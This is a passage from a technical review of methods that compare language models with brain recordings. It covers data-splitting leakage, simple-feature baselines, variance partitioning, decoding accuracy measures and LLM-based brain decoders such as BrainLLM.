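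Kauf and colleagues split the sentences at random so that the training set would include sentences from almost every passage and cover a wider range of meanings. Hadidi and colleagues reply that this is unnecessary with the Pereira data. Each of their folds holds out at most one passage per topic, so the regression always trains on other passages about the same topic, but never on other sentences from the test passages.

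The affected studies include one by Aw and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions raised their brain scores by about 6%, and one by Hosseini and colleagues, who found high scores in models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears. OASM matches GPT2-XL under shuffled splits without having learned from any text. This undermines the second study's argument, because a high score under those conditions does not make a model a plausible account of how children learn. The other conclusions may or may not hold, since shuffling affects some models and layers more than others, and a difference of a few per cent could shrink, vanish or grow with contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues recommend rerunning these comparisons.

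Among 28 language studies that used other datasets, Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one, a 2024 study by Mischler and colleagues. It used electrode recordings, which are less autocorrelated than fMRI, so shuffling probably distorted its results less.

More recent work on the original datasets has used stricter splits. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, kept each passage or topic of the Pereira data, and each story in the listening data, within one fold. Parra trained small GPT-2 models on either children's stories in English or computer code. In experiment 3, the models trained on English had an average correlation of 0.122 with the brain data, compared with 0.069 for those trained on code, a statistically reliable gap. A strict split can therefore still reveal differences between models. The gap did not appear in the ECoG data, and in the story data it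 was too small to remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Nastase's review and the published paper

In his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, Nastase called the 2025 preprint by Hadidi and colleagues "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors and wrote that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits on autocorrelated data. His main worry was that readers would take the study as a reason to dismiss all research that compares language models with brains. He cited two fMRI controversies, over "voodoo correlations" and "cluster failure", in which he thought people had taken a valid correction too far.

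Nastase therefore asked the researchers to name the studies that had the fault and those that did not. He spot-checked some papers himself and found that five by Caucheteux and colleagues explicitly described contiguous splits. Huth's group typically tests on a separate story, a 2022 study by Toneva and colleagues held out whole scanner runs, and all of Nastase's work with Hasson's group used contiguous splits. He admitted that this was a biased selection of papers he knew well, but the results agree with the later count of one faulty study in 28.

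The published version largely meets this request. It counts the affected studies, lists studies and their methods in a supplementary table, and states that the findings apply only to the three datasets. Its title is also more cautious, saying that spurious alignment "can emerge from non-robust methods", whereas the preprint's title said that illusions of alignment "emerge from fragile methods".

Hadidi and colleagues limited their conclusions instead of repeating their analyses on the larger story datasets that Nastase had suggested. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much their other criticisms apply to long stories.

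Nastase also asked whether the original researchers had removed slow drifts from the recordings, since OASM's success would be less surprising if they had not. The published paper reports that they had, and that the filter for the story data, with a cut-off of about 125 seconds, was stricter than the one for the Pereira data. So ordinary filtering is not enough to make a shuffled split safe. Hadidi and colleagues did not test other ways of processing the scans, and they list this as a limitation.

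### Splitting a continuous story

Training data can also leak into test data when the recordings use long stories. Binhuraib and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the Narratives and Little Prince recordings. Shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous blocks of time, and the scores fell further when the researchers also discarded brain images near the boundaries between blocks.

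The haemodynamic response lasts about 15 seconds, so images up to seven or eight apart partly reflect the same words. If a block of test images begins immediately after a block of training images, the first few test images partly reflect words that also shaped the training images.

Binhuraib and colleagues use their own timing baseline for such data, in which the similarity between time points *i* and *j* is exp(−|*i* − *j*| / ℓ), where ℓ sets how slowly the similarity fades. This baseline allows time points on either side of a passage or story boundary to resemble each other, which OASM does not, so it can show whether a contiguous split still leaks.

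The Harry Potter recordings would suffer badly from shuffling. With ten random folds, 99% of test images would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, taken only 2 seconds earlier or later. The four scanner runs offer a natural way to divide the data, because the breaks between them interrupt both the blood response and much of the slow drift. A sound procedure has these steps:

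1. Build the delayed copies of the activations separately for each run, and trim the images at both ends.
2. Hold out one run for testing, and fit the regression on the other three.
3. Choose the ridge penalty by holding out each of the three training runs in turn.
4. Repeat until every run has served as the test set.

There is no standard amount to trim. Binhuraib and colleagues removed ten images from each end of the LeBel stories, but 14 from the start and nine from the end of their Narratives story. The right amount depends partly on the language model's context, because the activations for the first words of a run may reflect text from the previous run. At two words per second, a 20-word context covers 10 seconds, or five images, which is easy to trim. A 512-word context covers more than four minutes, or 128 images, so trimming it would remove over a third of each run. Nastase mentions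 the cleaner solution of resetting the context at the boundary between folds, but the model then starts each run with no earlier text, while the reader remembers the previous part of the chapter.

Holding out runs also makes the score less precise, because four folds give only four estimates, each from a small training set. The test is still fairly easy in one respect, since all four runs come from the same chapter and share its characters, setting and style. A regression that does well on it may not work on another book.

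Larger datasets allow harder tests. Binhuraib and colleagues trained on some of the stories in the LeBel recordings and tested on a different one, which the participants had heard in five separate sessions. Nastase's review suggests going further by testing on words absent from the training text or on people whose scans were not used for fitting.

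## Checking what simple features already explain

GPT2-XL's activations may predict the responses to held-out passages because they carry very simple features. For example, longer sentences had to be read faster, and the sum of a sentence's token vectors reflects its length, so a regression could score well by picking up only sentence length. To test for this, researchers build a baseline from features that need no language model, then check how much the activations improve its predictions.

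### Variance partitioning and Ω

The joint regression used with OASM is an example of variance partitioning, which divides up the variance that two sets of features explain. Suppose a few simple features and a language model each predict a voxel with an R² of 0.03. If the joint R² is still 0.03, the two sets are redundant. If it is 0.06, they have nothing in common. Most results fall in between, and the joint R² then divides into three parts:

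only the language model = R²(both) − R²(simple)

only the simple features = R²(both) − R²(model)

shared = R²(simple) + R²(model) − R²(both)

Ω is the shared part divided by the language model's own R².

Feghhi and colleagues applied variance partitioning to Pereira experiment 2, using sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage, and static word embeddings as simple features. GPT2-XL alone reached an R² of 0.0315, the simple features alone 0.0285, and both together 0.0362. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0077 to the simple features, the simple features added 0.0047 to GPT2-XL, and the two shared 0.0238. The simple features thus accounted for about 76% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained (Ω = 0.0238/0.0315).

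With out-of-sample scores, the parts can take impossible values. Adding features to a regression gives it more weights to overfit, which can make its predictions worse and push Ω above 100%. To limit this, Feghhi and colleagues chose the best-scoring combination of features separately for each voxel, always keeping GPT2-XL in the joint regression. They used the test scores to choose, which inflates both the 0.0285 and the 0.0362. The subtraction cancels some of that inflation, but probably not all.

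The paper gives Ω for these features as 81.2%, not 76%, because Feghhi and colleagues calculated it for each of the nine participants and then averaged the results. The 76% describes GPT2-XL's total predictive success, so it gives more weight to the readers whom the model predicts well. Suppose GPT2-XL reaches an R² of 0.05 in one reader, with 70% accounted for by the simple features, and 0.01 in another, with 95% accounted for. The average of the two percentages is 82.5%, but averaging the R² values first gives 74%, because the first reader then counts five times as much. Feghhi and colleagues also capped each person's share at 100%, but a cap can only lower the average. The higher published figure therefore means that simple features tend to account for more in the readers whom GPT2-XL predicts poorly.

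### Four layers of control

Feghhi and colleagues added their features in order of complexity, so that each one was credited only with what the simpler ones left unexplained.

The first layer has five numbers per sentence: its word count and four that mark whether it comes first, second, third or fourth in its passage. The second adds static embeddings of the content words, summed over the sentence after each pronoun is replaced with the noun it refers to. The third has a separate vector for each sense of a word, so "mouse" has one vector for the computer device and another for the animal.

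The fourth layer represents grammar. For each sentence, the researchers generated others with the same structure by swapping in random content words of the same grammatical type, so "The old nurse thanked the pilot" might become "The small engine pulled the wagon". They ran 100 of these through GPT2-XL and averaged the activations, which should cancel out the meanings and keep the structure.

| Features in the baseline | R² without GPT2-XL (exp. 2) | R² with GPT2-XL (exp. 2) | Ω, exp. 2 | Ω, exp. 3 |
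|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 0.0147 | 0.0340 | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 0.0285 | 0.0362 | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 0.0324 | 0.0377 | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + syntax | 0.0354 | 0.0388 | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The first two layers account for most of the result, and neither uses a word's context except to resolve pronouns. Even resolving pronouns proved unnecessary, since Ω was 85.4% in experiment 2 and 90.1% in experiment 3 when the researchers used GloVe vectors on the original text. Replacing GPT2-XL with RoBERTa-Large, a bidirectional transformer, gave nearly the same results.

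The last two rows need a more careful reading. The syntax features are averaged GPT2-XL activations, so they show what kind of information the model's predictions rely on but are not a replacement for it. Each added set of features also increases the number of possible combinations, and picking the best of more combinations for each voxel raises the baseline even if the new features are useless. This may explain some of the rise from 81% to 90%.

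### Position, word rate and GloVe

Hadidi and colleagues repeated this analysis in 2026 with a simpler baseline and more models. Their baseline combined the position of each sentence with the word rate, which for the Pereira data is the number of words in the sentence. These two features matched static embeddings on that dataset. On the ECoG recordings of single sentences, shown one word at a time, position alone rivalled the contextual models. On the short stories, position and word rate together outperformed the contextual models.

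On the Pereira data, position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Position alone accounted for over 80% on the ECoG data, and position and word rate accounted for nearly 100% on the stories. The stories figure is unstable because GPT2-XL explained almost no variance there. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of the Pereira voxels, 4.7% of the electrodes and none of the story regions. The main findings held for RoBERTa-Large, a recurrent model and a model from Meta's Llama family.

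The 3.4% counts only the voxels in which a few hundred sentences are enough to detect an improvement, so many others could gain a little from GPT2-XL without passing the test. By a rough calculation, a voxel with the average gain of 0.0077 from the 2024 analysis would produce a t-value of at most 0.9 over 384 sentences, while significance after correction requires a value near 3. Across participants, GPT2-XL did predict the Pereira data significantly better than the baseline when the researchers used the last token or the sum of the tokens.

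Where position and GPT2-XL predict the same variance, the regression cannot show which of them is closer to what the brain is doing, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge. Many passages in experiment 2 present their information in a similar order, so a sentence's position also gives some information about its content. In the ECoG recordings, activity in many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the team that collected the data took this rise as a sign that the reader was building up a meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the rise well, and so would a model that builds up a meaning.

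In story experiments, a word's position can help predict the signal because of a recording artefact. Antonello and colleagues found that the signal in some voxels drifts up or down over the first minute or so of a scan, possibly because the magnetisation is settling, filtering works badly at the edges of a recording, or the brain is adapting. A language model given up to 512 tokens of context indirectly encodes how long ago the story began, because early words have little text before them, and the regression can use this to predict the drift. The effect lasted about 100 seconds and inflated scores by up to 20%, mostly in areas that process the sound of speech, such as early auditory cortex. Antonello and colleagues therefore excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from scoring.

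### Why untrained models beat chance

Schrimpf and colleagues attributed the high scores of untrained models to the transformer architecture. AlKhamissi and colleagues built on this idea in 2024, proposing that the brain's language system be thought of as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder. Feghhi and colleagues found two simpler explanations for the scores.

The first is the position vector, which GPT2-XL adds to every token and which depends only on the token's place in the input. In an untrained network these vectors are random but the same for every passage. The third sentences of two passages cover roughly the same positions, so their summed activations resemble each other.

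The second explanation concerns sentence length. Inside each layer, GPT2-XL passes its numbers through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. If the inputs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the outputs average about 0.28, so every token adds a similar offset, whatever the word. The offset sums to about 2.8 over 10 tokens and 5.6 over 20, so a weighted sum of these totals can recover the length of the sentence.

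The choice of best layer fits this account. In experiment 2, where position was the more useful feature, the best layer of the untrained network was the input layer in six of ten random initialisations. That layer contains the position vectors but comes before any GELU. In experiment 3, where length mattered more, the best layer was never the input layer.

Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of the untrained network's explained variance in experiment 2 and all of it in experiment 3. Adding the untrained network to these features significantly improved predictions in under 2% of voxels before correction for multiple tests, and in none after correction. Even the uncorrected figure is below the 5% expected by chance in a well-calibrated test. Hadidi and colleagues extended the result to all three datasets, where position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL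 explained, so the architecture itself explained little or nothing more in these data.

Untrained models can also benefit from repeated words in story recordings. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that untrained models predicted a significant part of the signal, and that the best were a recurrent network and an "untrained GloVe", which gives each word a fixed random vector. The vectors carry no meaning, but a regression can use them to learn the average response to "the" or "and" in the training stories and apply it to the test story. An untrained transformer gives the same word a different vector in each context, which may be why it did worse. Training improved every type of model in the same brain regions. Random word vectors are a useful extra baseline for measuring how much a model gains from recognising repeated words in stories.

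Parra found that trained models' brain-alignment scores fell when he removed positional information, and concluded that this information is key to alignment. But position vectors indicate sentence length as well as word order, so the fall alone does not show that word order matters. Some bidirectional models also came close to their full scores without positional information, especially when Parra compressed their activations with principal component analysis.

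### Meaning or syntax

Kauf and colleagues tested which aspects of a sentence GPT2-XL needs to predict the brain's response to it. They altered the 627 Pereira sentences in 16 ways before giving them to the model, then predicted the responses of people who had read the originals. Some conditions changed the word order, from a single swap of neighbouring words to a complete reversal. Others deleted words. For the sentence "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen", keeping only the nouns and pronouns leaves "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen", and keeping only the function words leaves "in every to that". A third group replaced the whole sentence with a paraphrase or with a sentence of more distant meaning. As a control, they used lists of random words matched to the sentences in length.

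Content words contributed much more to the match than word order or function words did. The alterations that reduced brain scores also moved the activations further from those of the original sentence and made the text harder for GPT2-XL to predict.

A regression fitted on normal sentences may fail on scrambled ones because their activations are unlike those it was fitted on, even if the lost information was irrelevant to the brain. Kauf and colleagues therefore also fitted regressions on altered text, and the pattern held. It also held when they gave GPT2-XL each sentence without the rest of its passage. Position in the passage can't easily explain that result, since the model has no direct information about it. They relate their findings to earlier evidence that the human language network responds as strongly to scrambled sentences as to intact ones, provided that words that belong together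 stay close.

Hadidi and colleagues reply that the Pereira data cannot separate meaning from syntax. Position and word rate alone accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained, and adding GloVe to them significantly improved only 7.6% of voxels. For syntax features like those of the 2024 study, position and word rate accounted for over 80%, and almost no voxels improved. (The published figure is 0.00066% of voxels, which is less than a tenth of one voxel. It was probably meant as a proportion, which would be about nine of the 13,553.)

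The two papers' findings are largely compatible. If length, position and static embeddings account for most of GPT2-XL's score, then scrambling a sentence should lower that score only slightly, because none of those features depends on word order. Kauf and colleagues interpret the small effect of word order as evidence about the brain and the model, while Hadidi and colleagues argue that it may only reflect a dataset in which syntax varies along with simpler features.

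A second weakness in the 2024 experiment is its shuffled split. Content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" identify the passage a sentence came from, unlike function words such as "in every to that". A regression trained on neighbouring sentences can use the content words to find the right passage and predict whatever the brain responses to that passage have in common, including drift. That would make content words look important even if the brain responded equally to grammar. Feghhi and colleagues warn against shuffled splits even when the model processes each sentence separately. Kauf and colleagues may still be right, but the experiment needs repeating with whole passages held out.

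### The defence from story research

Nastase's objections to the small samples, impoverished texts and localizer-chosen voxels apply to these baselines too. In *Open reviews* he also raises a concern about the timing of the experiment. If the signal rises whenever text appears and then tapers off, position will predict it for reasons unrelated to language, and the rise and fall may obscure what a language model could explain. His own group adds predictors for such on-and-off effects.

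He also points out that researchers who use stories have controlled for simple features for years. In 2016 Huth and colleagues included word rate, phoneme rate and the individual phonemes (speech sounds) alongside features of meaning. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues did much the same in 2024, but added an indicator for silence and gave all these simple features their own ridge penalty.

Hadidi and colleagues accept these limits, and add that small datasets put large models at a disadvantage, so overfitting may hide GPT2-XL's real contribution. Feghhi and colleagues expect that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger in datasets with many hours per person. But this defence is stronger for word rate than for position. Hadidi and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed had considered position in their controls, and the drift that Antonello and colleagues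 described shows that position is a problem in long stories too.

Word rate helps predict brain activity during stories, but other features can also contribute. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026), which modeled whole networks of brain regions, found that word rate strongly predicted activity in auditory cortex and moderately predicted activity in the language network. It also tested surprisal, −log P(word | context), which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. The part of surprisal that word rate could not explain still predicted activity in the language network, and did so better than it predicted activity in auditory cortex. This control is fairly weak, though. Rare words tend to be surprising, for example, so the result might partly reflect word frequency.

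### Matched controls on other recordings

A harder test is to compare a language model with controls that imitate its statistical properties. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) did this for eight small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. It used two sets of recordings from electrodes in patients' brains and one set of MEG recordings, all made while people followed films, a podcast or stories. The controls included random features with as many dimensions as the activations, random features with the same autocorrelation, activations shifted in time, and activations for text with the words shuffled. In each comparison, the model had to beat the strongest control available.

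It did so in 67 of 432 comparisons: 38 of 144 for the films, 29 of 144 for the podcast and none for the MEG data. The comparisons cover every combination of model, dataset, layer and six linguistic quantities, so they overlap heavily and are not independent tests. Eighteen of the 67 involved the embedding layer, which comes before the model has used any context.

Averaged over participants, the models scored below the strongest control in all three datasets, by 0.044 to 0.067 in correlation. This gap exaggerates the models' weakness, because the best of many noisy controls scores high partly by chance. If a model and nine controls were equally good, the model would come first only one time in ten. But even compared with one type of control at a time, the models did no better than four of the five types that Jia plotted, and only slightly better than the fifth.

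The main difficulty is that the models predicted almost nothing. The average correlation was 0.0058 for the films, 0.0033 for the podcast and −0.0001 for MEG, and none was reliably different from zero. Only 5,541 of the 11,232 raw scores were positive, which is just under half and about what chance would give, although Jia describes positive prediction as widespread. The procedure can work, since it detected an artificial signal planted in the data when the signal was strong enough. Jia also notes the small samples and small models. With raw scores this low, the study provides little evidence about how much of a successful prediction would survive matched controls.

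Yang and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with FastText, a static embedding, on held-out scanner runs of *The Little Prince*, heard by 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers. Predictions were clearly above chance, but BERT had no consistent advantage in any of the three languages. For the English data, they then used BERT's own input layer as the static representation. It has the same width as the final layer and comes from the same training, so the main difference is context. Using a joint regression with a separate penalty for each layer, they found that context did explain some variance of its own.

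Yang and colleagues got their highest scores in primary auditory cortex, even though BERT received only text. Word rate is the likely reason. Their method adds up the vectors of all recently heard words, so the predictors grow when the speaker talks faster, and word rate strongly predicts activity in auditory cortex. This raises the scores of static and contextual vectors alike, which can hide a difference between them. The comparison may also underestimate the benefit of context, because BERT was given only the current sentence, while the listeners had heard the whole story so far.

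## Decoding: recovering model representations from brain images

Decoding scores often look more impressive than encoding scores, but they are easier to misread. The usual measures are lenient, and the newest decoders include a language model that can generate plausible text without any information from the scan.

### How Pereira's decoder works

Pereira and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each participant, using that person's brain images for the 180 concepts of experiment 1. They paired each image with the GloVe vector of the concept's word.

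They first cut each image from about 50,000 voxels to 5,000. For each voxel, they fitted ridge regressions that predicted each of GloVe's 300 dimensions from the activity in the cube formed by that voxel and its 26 neighbours. They correlated these predictions with the true values for held-out training concepts and used the highest of the 300 correlations as the voxel's score, so a voxel could score well by helping to predict a single dimension. The decoder used the 5,000 voxels with the highest scores.

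The researchers then fitted one ridge regression per dimension, each with its own penalty, estimating 1.5 million weights (5,000 × 300) from 180 images.

Applying the decoder's weights to a sentence's brain image gave 300 numbers, which were compared with the sentence's text vector, the average of the GloVe vectors of its content words. The training data contained no images from the passages in experiments 2 and 3, so the decoder had to generalize from single concepts to whole sentences and from one scanning session to another. This design also avoids the leak that inflates encoding scores under shuffled splits, because the decoder never trains on a test sentence's neighbours.

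### Pairwise accuracy and rank accuracy

Pereira and colleagues scored the decoder in two ways. For pairwise accuracy, they took two stimuli and computed four correlations, between each decoded vector and each text vector. The pair counted as correct if the highest of the four was between a decoded vector and its own text. For rank accuracy, they ordered all *N* candidate texts by their similarity to one decoded vector and noted the position of the right one:

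rank accuracy = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (N − 1)

The score is 1 if the right text always comes first and 0 if it always comes last. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

In experiment 1, they trained on 170 concepts and decoded the other ten, rotating until they had decoded all 180. Pairwise accuracy averaged 0.77 across the 16 participants, and rank accuracy averaged 0.74. These figures come from brain images averaged over the three ways of presenting a word. Pairwise accuracy was lower for each type of presentation alone, at 0.73 for pictures, 0.69 for sentences and 0.64 for word clouds.

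The researchers used pairwise comparisons of sentences at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level compares, for example, a sentence about an accordion with one about a butterfly, the next with one about a clarinet, and the hardest with another sentence about the accordion.

| Measure | Experiment 2 (384 sentences) | Experiment 3 (243 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, different topics | 0.81 | 0.85 |
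| Pairwise, same topic but different passages | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise, same passage | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Average position of the right sentence | about 93rd | about 52nd |

Every participant scored significantly above chance in every comparison. Pairwise accuracy was about the same however much the two sentences differed in their number of content words, except for a slight rise in the 1–2% of pairs with the largest differences. This check was needed because a difference in length might have made sentences easier to tell apart.

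### What a score of 0.76 hides

The last row of the table follows from the formula. With 384 candidates, a rank accuracy of 0.76 puts the correct sentence at an average position of 1 + 0.24 × 383, or about 93rd. Guessing would put it at about 192nd. The decoder therefore roughly halves the average position, which is an achievement with a signal this noisy but still far from recovering a sentence from a scan. Individual sentences may rank anywhere from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

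A decoder can reach this level with very little information about a sentence. Experiment 2 has 24 topics with 16 sentences each. A decoder that always identified the right topic and then guessed among its sentences would have a rank accuracy of 0.98. One that identified only which half of the topics a sentence came from (say, living things versus everything else) and then guessed within that half would score 0.75.

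Karamolegkou and colleagues make the same point about pairwise accuracy with an example unrelated to meaning. Suppose brain activity reveals only whether a word is long or short, and half the words are long. The decoder is always right on pairs with one long and one short word and performs at chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.75. They note that published scores tend to fall between 0.7 and 0.8.

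Pereira's decoder must have picked up more than one such distinction, because a decoder that only sorted topics into halves would score 0.5 on pairs of sentences from the same passage. But the scores do not show what else it picked up.

In a more open-ended test, Pereira and colleagues ranked about 30,000 words by their similarity to the decoded vector and found the highest-ranked word that appeared in the sentence. That word was in the top 1%, or about 300 words, for 24% of the sentences in experiment 2 and 33% in experiment 3. Guessing would achieve this for about 5% of sentences, by a rough calculation from the chance scores they report. For most sentences, though, none of the words ranked that high.

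### Stricter measures

Minnema and Herbelot (2019), in *From brain space to distributional space*, rebuilt the decoder for the 180 concepts and evaluated it more strictly. They measured how close each decoded vector was to the true GloVe vector, how well the decoder predicted each dimension, and whether words had the same neighbours in the decoded space as in GloVe. They also averaged the decoded vectors from all 16 participants.

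| Measure | Random vectors | One person's decoder, on average | Decoded vectors averaged over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Cosine similarity to the true vector | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| R² | −3.19 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Match of similarity structure (RSA) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

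Pairwise and rank accuracy are close to the original results, but the other scores are poor. A perfect prediction would have a cosine similarity of 1, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. An overlap of 0.05 means that about one of a word's ten nearest neighbours was right, compared with roughly 0.5 expected by chance.

Both sets of scores can be correct because a decoded vector can be far from its target and still be slightly closer to it than to the vectors for most of the other 179 words. The ranking measures depend only on this relative closeness. Pairwise accuracy is especially lenient because one good prediction can make up for a bad one. If the decoded vector for "cat" is accurate enough, the pair "cat" and "dog" counts as correct however bad the vector for "dog" is. Minnema and Herbelot point out that if "dog" were the only badly decoded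 word, pairwise accuracy could still be 100%.

Replacing ridge regression with a simple neural network or one designed for images made the results worse. Adding the sentence images from experiment 2 to the training data helped a little, and the researchers suspect that 180 images are too few to learn a precise mapping. Averaging over people helped much more, presumably because the errors of 16 separate decoders partly cancel.

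Top-*k* accuracy is easier to interpret, since it is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the decoder's first *k* choices. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues used it on Pereira's data in *Improving Brain Decoding Methods and Evaluation*, and made the task harder by testing the decoder on people whose scans were not in the training data. An earlier version of the work, *Brain2Word* (2020), argues that a practical decoder needs to work on new people because recording the 180 images takes about four hours per person.

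The decoder's first choice was right only 2.6% of the time, and the right word was in its top five 9.8% of the time. After further training on data from the person being tested, these figures rose to 4.2% and 12.9%. If the candidates were the 180 words, guessing would give 0.6% and 2.8%, so the decoder clearly beat chance.

### Which model's representations are easiest to decode

Pereira and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced GloVe with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one. In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) extended the comparison by training decoders on the images from experiment 2 to predict seven kinds of sentence vector. One was GloVe, and the others came from networks trained to reconstruct neighbouring sentences, judge whether one sentence follows logically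 from another, recognise how sentences connect in a discourse, translate into French, match captions to pictures, or detect sentiment.

Decoding was above chance for all but the sentiment network. The best model ranked the right sentence about 100th out of 384, and the top four (GloVe, skip-thought, and the inference and discourse networks) did not differ significantly. People reading a sentence are presumably not doing all of these tasks at once. Gauthier and Ivanova concluded that the method cannot identify which task the brain is performing, since vectors built for very different purposes can be decoded about equally well. The top four sets of vectors were also fairly easy to predict from one another, which suggests that the decoders were using something they share.

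They also criticise the phrase "semantic representation". A GloVe vector reflects a word's frequency, its grammatical behaviour and category relations, such as a dog being an animal. A decoder might use any of these to predict the vector, so the result would equally support the claim that the decoder had captured "elements of syntax".

Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, then asked which kinds of training make a model's vectors easier to decode. They trained BERT further on one task at a time, for only 250 steps each. Four tasks were standard: recognising paraphrases, answering questions, judging logical inference and detecting sentiment. They also designed tasks to discourage a particular kind of information. In two of these, BERT filled in missing words in text with its words shuffled, either within each sentence or across a paragraph.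 In another, it predicted only the missing word's part of speech.

On average, training on the standard tasks made the vectors harder to decode from experiment 2, and paraphrasing was the only task that did no significant harm. Training on shuffled paragraphs made the vectors easier to decode than those of the original BERT or GloVe. A separate test tried to recover each sentence's grammatical structure from the word vectors. It found that the models trained on shuffled text had lost much of their information about syntax but still had more than GloVe.

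Gauthier and Levy leave open the possibility that the brain processes syntax. They suggest that fMRI may be too slow to detect it, that a linear decoder may be unable to extract it, or that participants, who were told only to think about the sentences, may have read them superficially. Their result agrees with Kauf and colleagues' later finding that content words matter more than word order, but both studies face the objection that the Pereira data cannot separate meaning from syntax. Gauthier and Levy report using eight-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept each passage within one fold.

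Another possible explanation is that some models' vectors are easier to decode than others. In encoding, researchers score every model against the same recordings, but in decoding, each model supplies its own target. Training on shuffled paragraphs rewards a model for tracking the general subject, so its vectors may vary mainly by topic, which is what a blurred, slow signal reveals best. In any comparison of this kind, a model with simpler vectors could therefore score higher without being any more like the brain.

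This problem affects Gauthier and Levy's two measures differently. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the target vectors, so it can fall just because training has shrunk them, while average rank does not depend on scale. Continued ordinary training and the part-of-speech task both reduced the squared error without significantly changing the rank. Training on shuffled paragraphs improved both measures, so scale cannot be the whole explanation, but the better rank could still reflect an easier, topic-like target.

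### Decoders that write text

A decoded vector is not a sentence, and for years researchers could only use it to choose among prepared candidates. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, produced running text instead. They first fitted an encoding model to each person's scans, using 16 hours of podcasts according to Mesa, in *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?* They then ran it in reverse. A language model proposed ways to continue the text, the encoding model predicted the brain response to each, and the decoder kept the proposals whose predicted responses best fitted the real scan. Bayes' rule gives the logic:

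log P(text | scan) = log P(scan | text) + log P(text) + constant

The encoding model supplies the first term on the right, and the language model supplies the second.

The decoder's output can be very close in meaning to the test story. Where the narrator says "i had no shoes on i was crying i had no wallet", the decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse" from one participant's scan. For the same ten seconds, the text decoded from another participant's scan included "i have a girlfriend i don't mind at all", which is unrelated to the story. Much of the published output is similarly fluent and in the right genre but about something else.

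The equation explains why. Suppose the language model gives the phrase a person heard a hundredth of the probability it gives a more common phrase. The decoder will then choose the true phrase only if the scan is more than 100 times as probable given that phrase as given the common one. If the scan carries no information, it fits both phrases equally well, and the decoder chooses the common one. Its text is still grammatical and believable, and a reader will find some matches with the original, because ordinary stories often include cars, arguments and phone calls.

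*BrainLLM* gives brain images to a language model, Meta's Llama-2, as input. A small network, the brain adapter, converts four successive images into vectors of the kind Llama-2 uses for tokens, and these go before the text prompt. Training changes only the adapter's weights, about 6 million, and leaves Llama-2's 7 billion unchanged.

For the Pereira data, they cut each sentence into thirds, gave the model the first third or the first two, and had it write the next, so it started from correct words that the participant had read. Given "A wall is a" and the scan, it wrote "structure that defines and sometimes protects an area", which almost exactly matched the real sentence. With the wrong scan it wrote "vertical structure made of stone, brick or concrete", which is also a sensible definition of a wall, because the prompt had already supplied the subject.

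### Controls that expose the language model's share

The wrong scan in that example was a control. The researchers shuffled the brain recordings so that each prompt came with a scan from another moment, and kept everything else the same. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of generated words that also occur in the true text. On the Pereira data, BrainLLM scored 0.343 with the right scans and 0.327 with the shuffled ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the score with shuffled scans was still 95% of the score with the right ones.

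Comparing results from the right scan with those from a shuffled one shows that the scans help modestly. The true continuation was more probable with the right scan in 64.9% of cases for the Pereira data, 66.5% for Narratives and 78.9% for LeBel 2023, which has the most data per person. The figure would be 50% if scans carried no information. Human judges who compared outputs for the LeBel stories preferred the one from the right scan in 48.4% of cases and the one from the shuffled scan in 39.2%, and could not decide in the rest.

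A common alternative is to compare the decoder with an ordinary language model that receives no brain input. This test is too easy, because the shuffled version of BrainLLM also clearly beat the ordinary model. While training on scans, the adapter also learns what the dataset's texts are like, such as the encyclopedia style of the Pereira sentences, and it can use this knowledge whichever scan it receives. The same effect appeared in the method of Tang and colleagues. A decoder's advantage over an ordinary language model can therefore come from the training texts rather than from the brain scans.

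Replacing scans with random numbers is a weaker control than shuffling the scans, because random numbers may be so unlike real data that the adapter produces poor input for the language model. The real scans would then seem more informative than they are.

Shuffling the test scans does not reveal whether the decoder benefits from having trained on a test sentence's neighbours, because shuffling removes that benefit along with any other information the scans provide about the sentence. BrainLLM's training and test sets shared no text or scans, but the paper does not mention keeping each passage entirely in one set.

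The other major source of help for a decoder is being given the correct preceding words. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Zou and colleagues in which a decoder filled in a missing word using both the surrounding text and a brain image. Its first guess was right about 30% of the time, but a model that had only the text scored just 0.03 lower. A practical decoder would not have this text and would have to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

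BrainLLM's researchers tested this harder setting on a ten-minute story from the LeBel recordings, and compared their system with that of Tang and colleagues.

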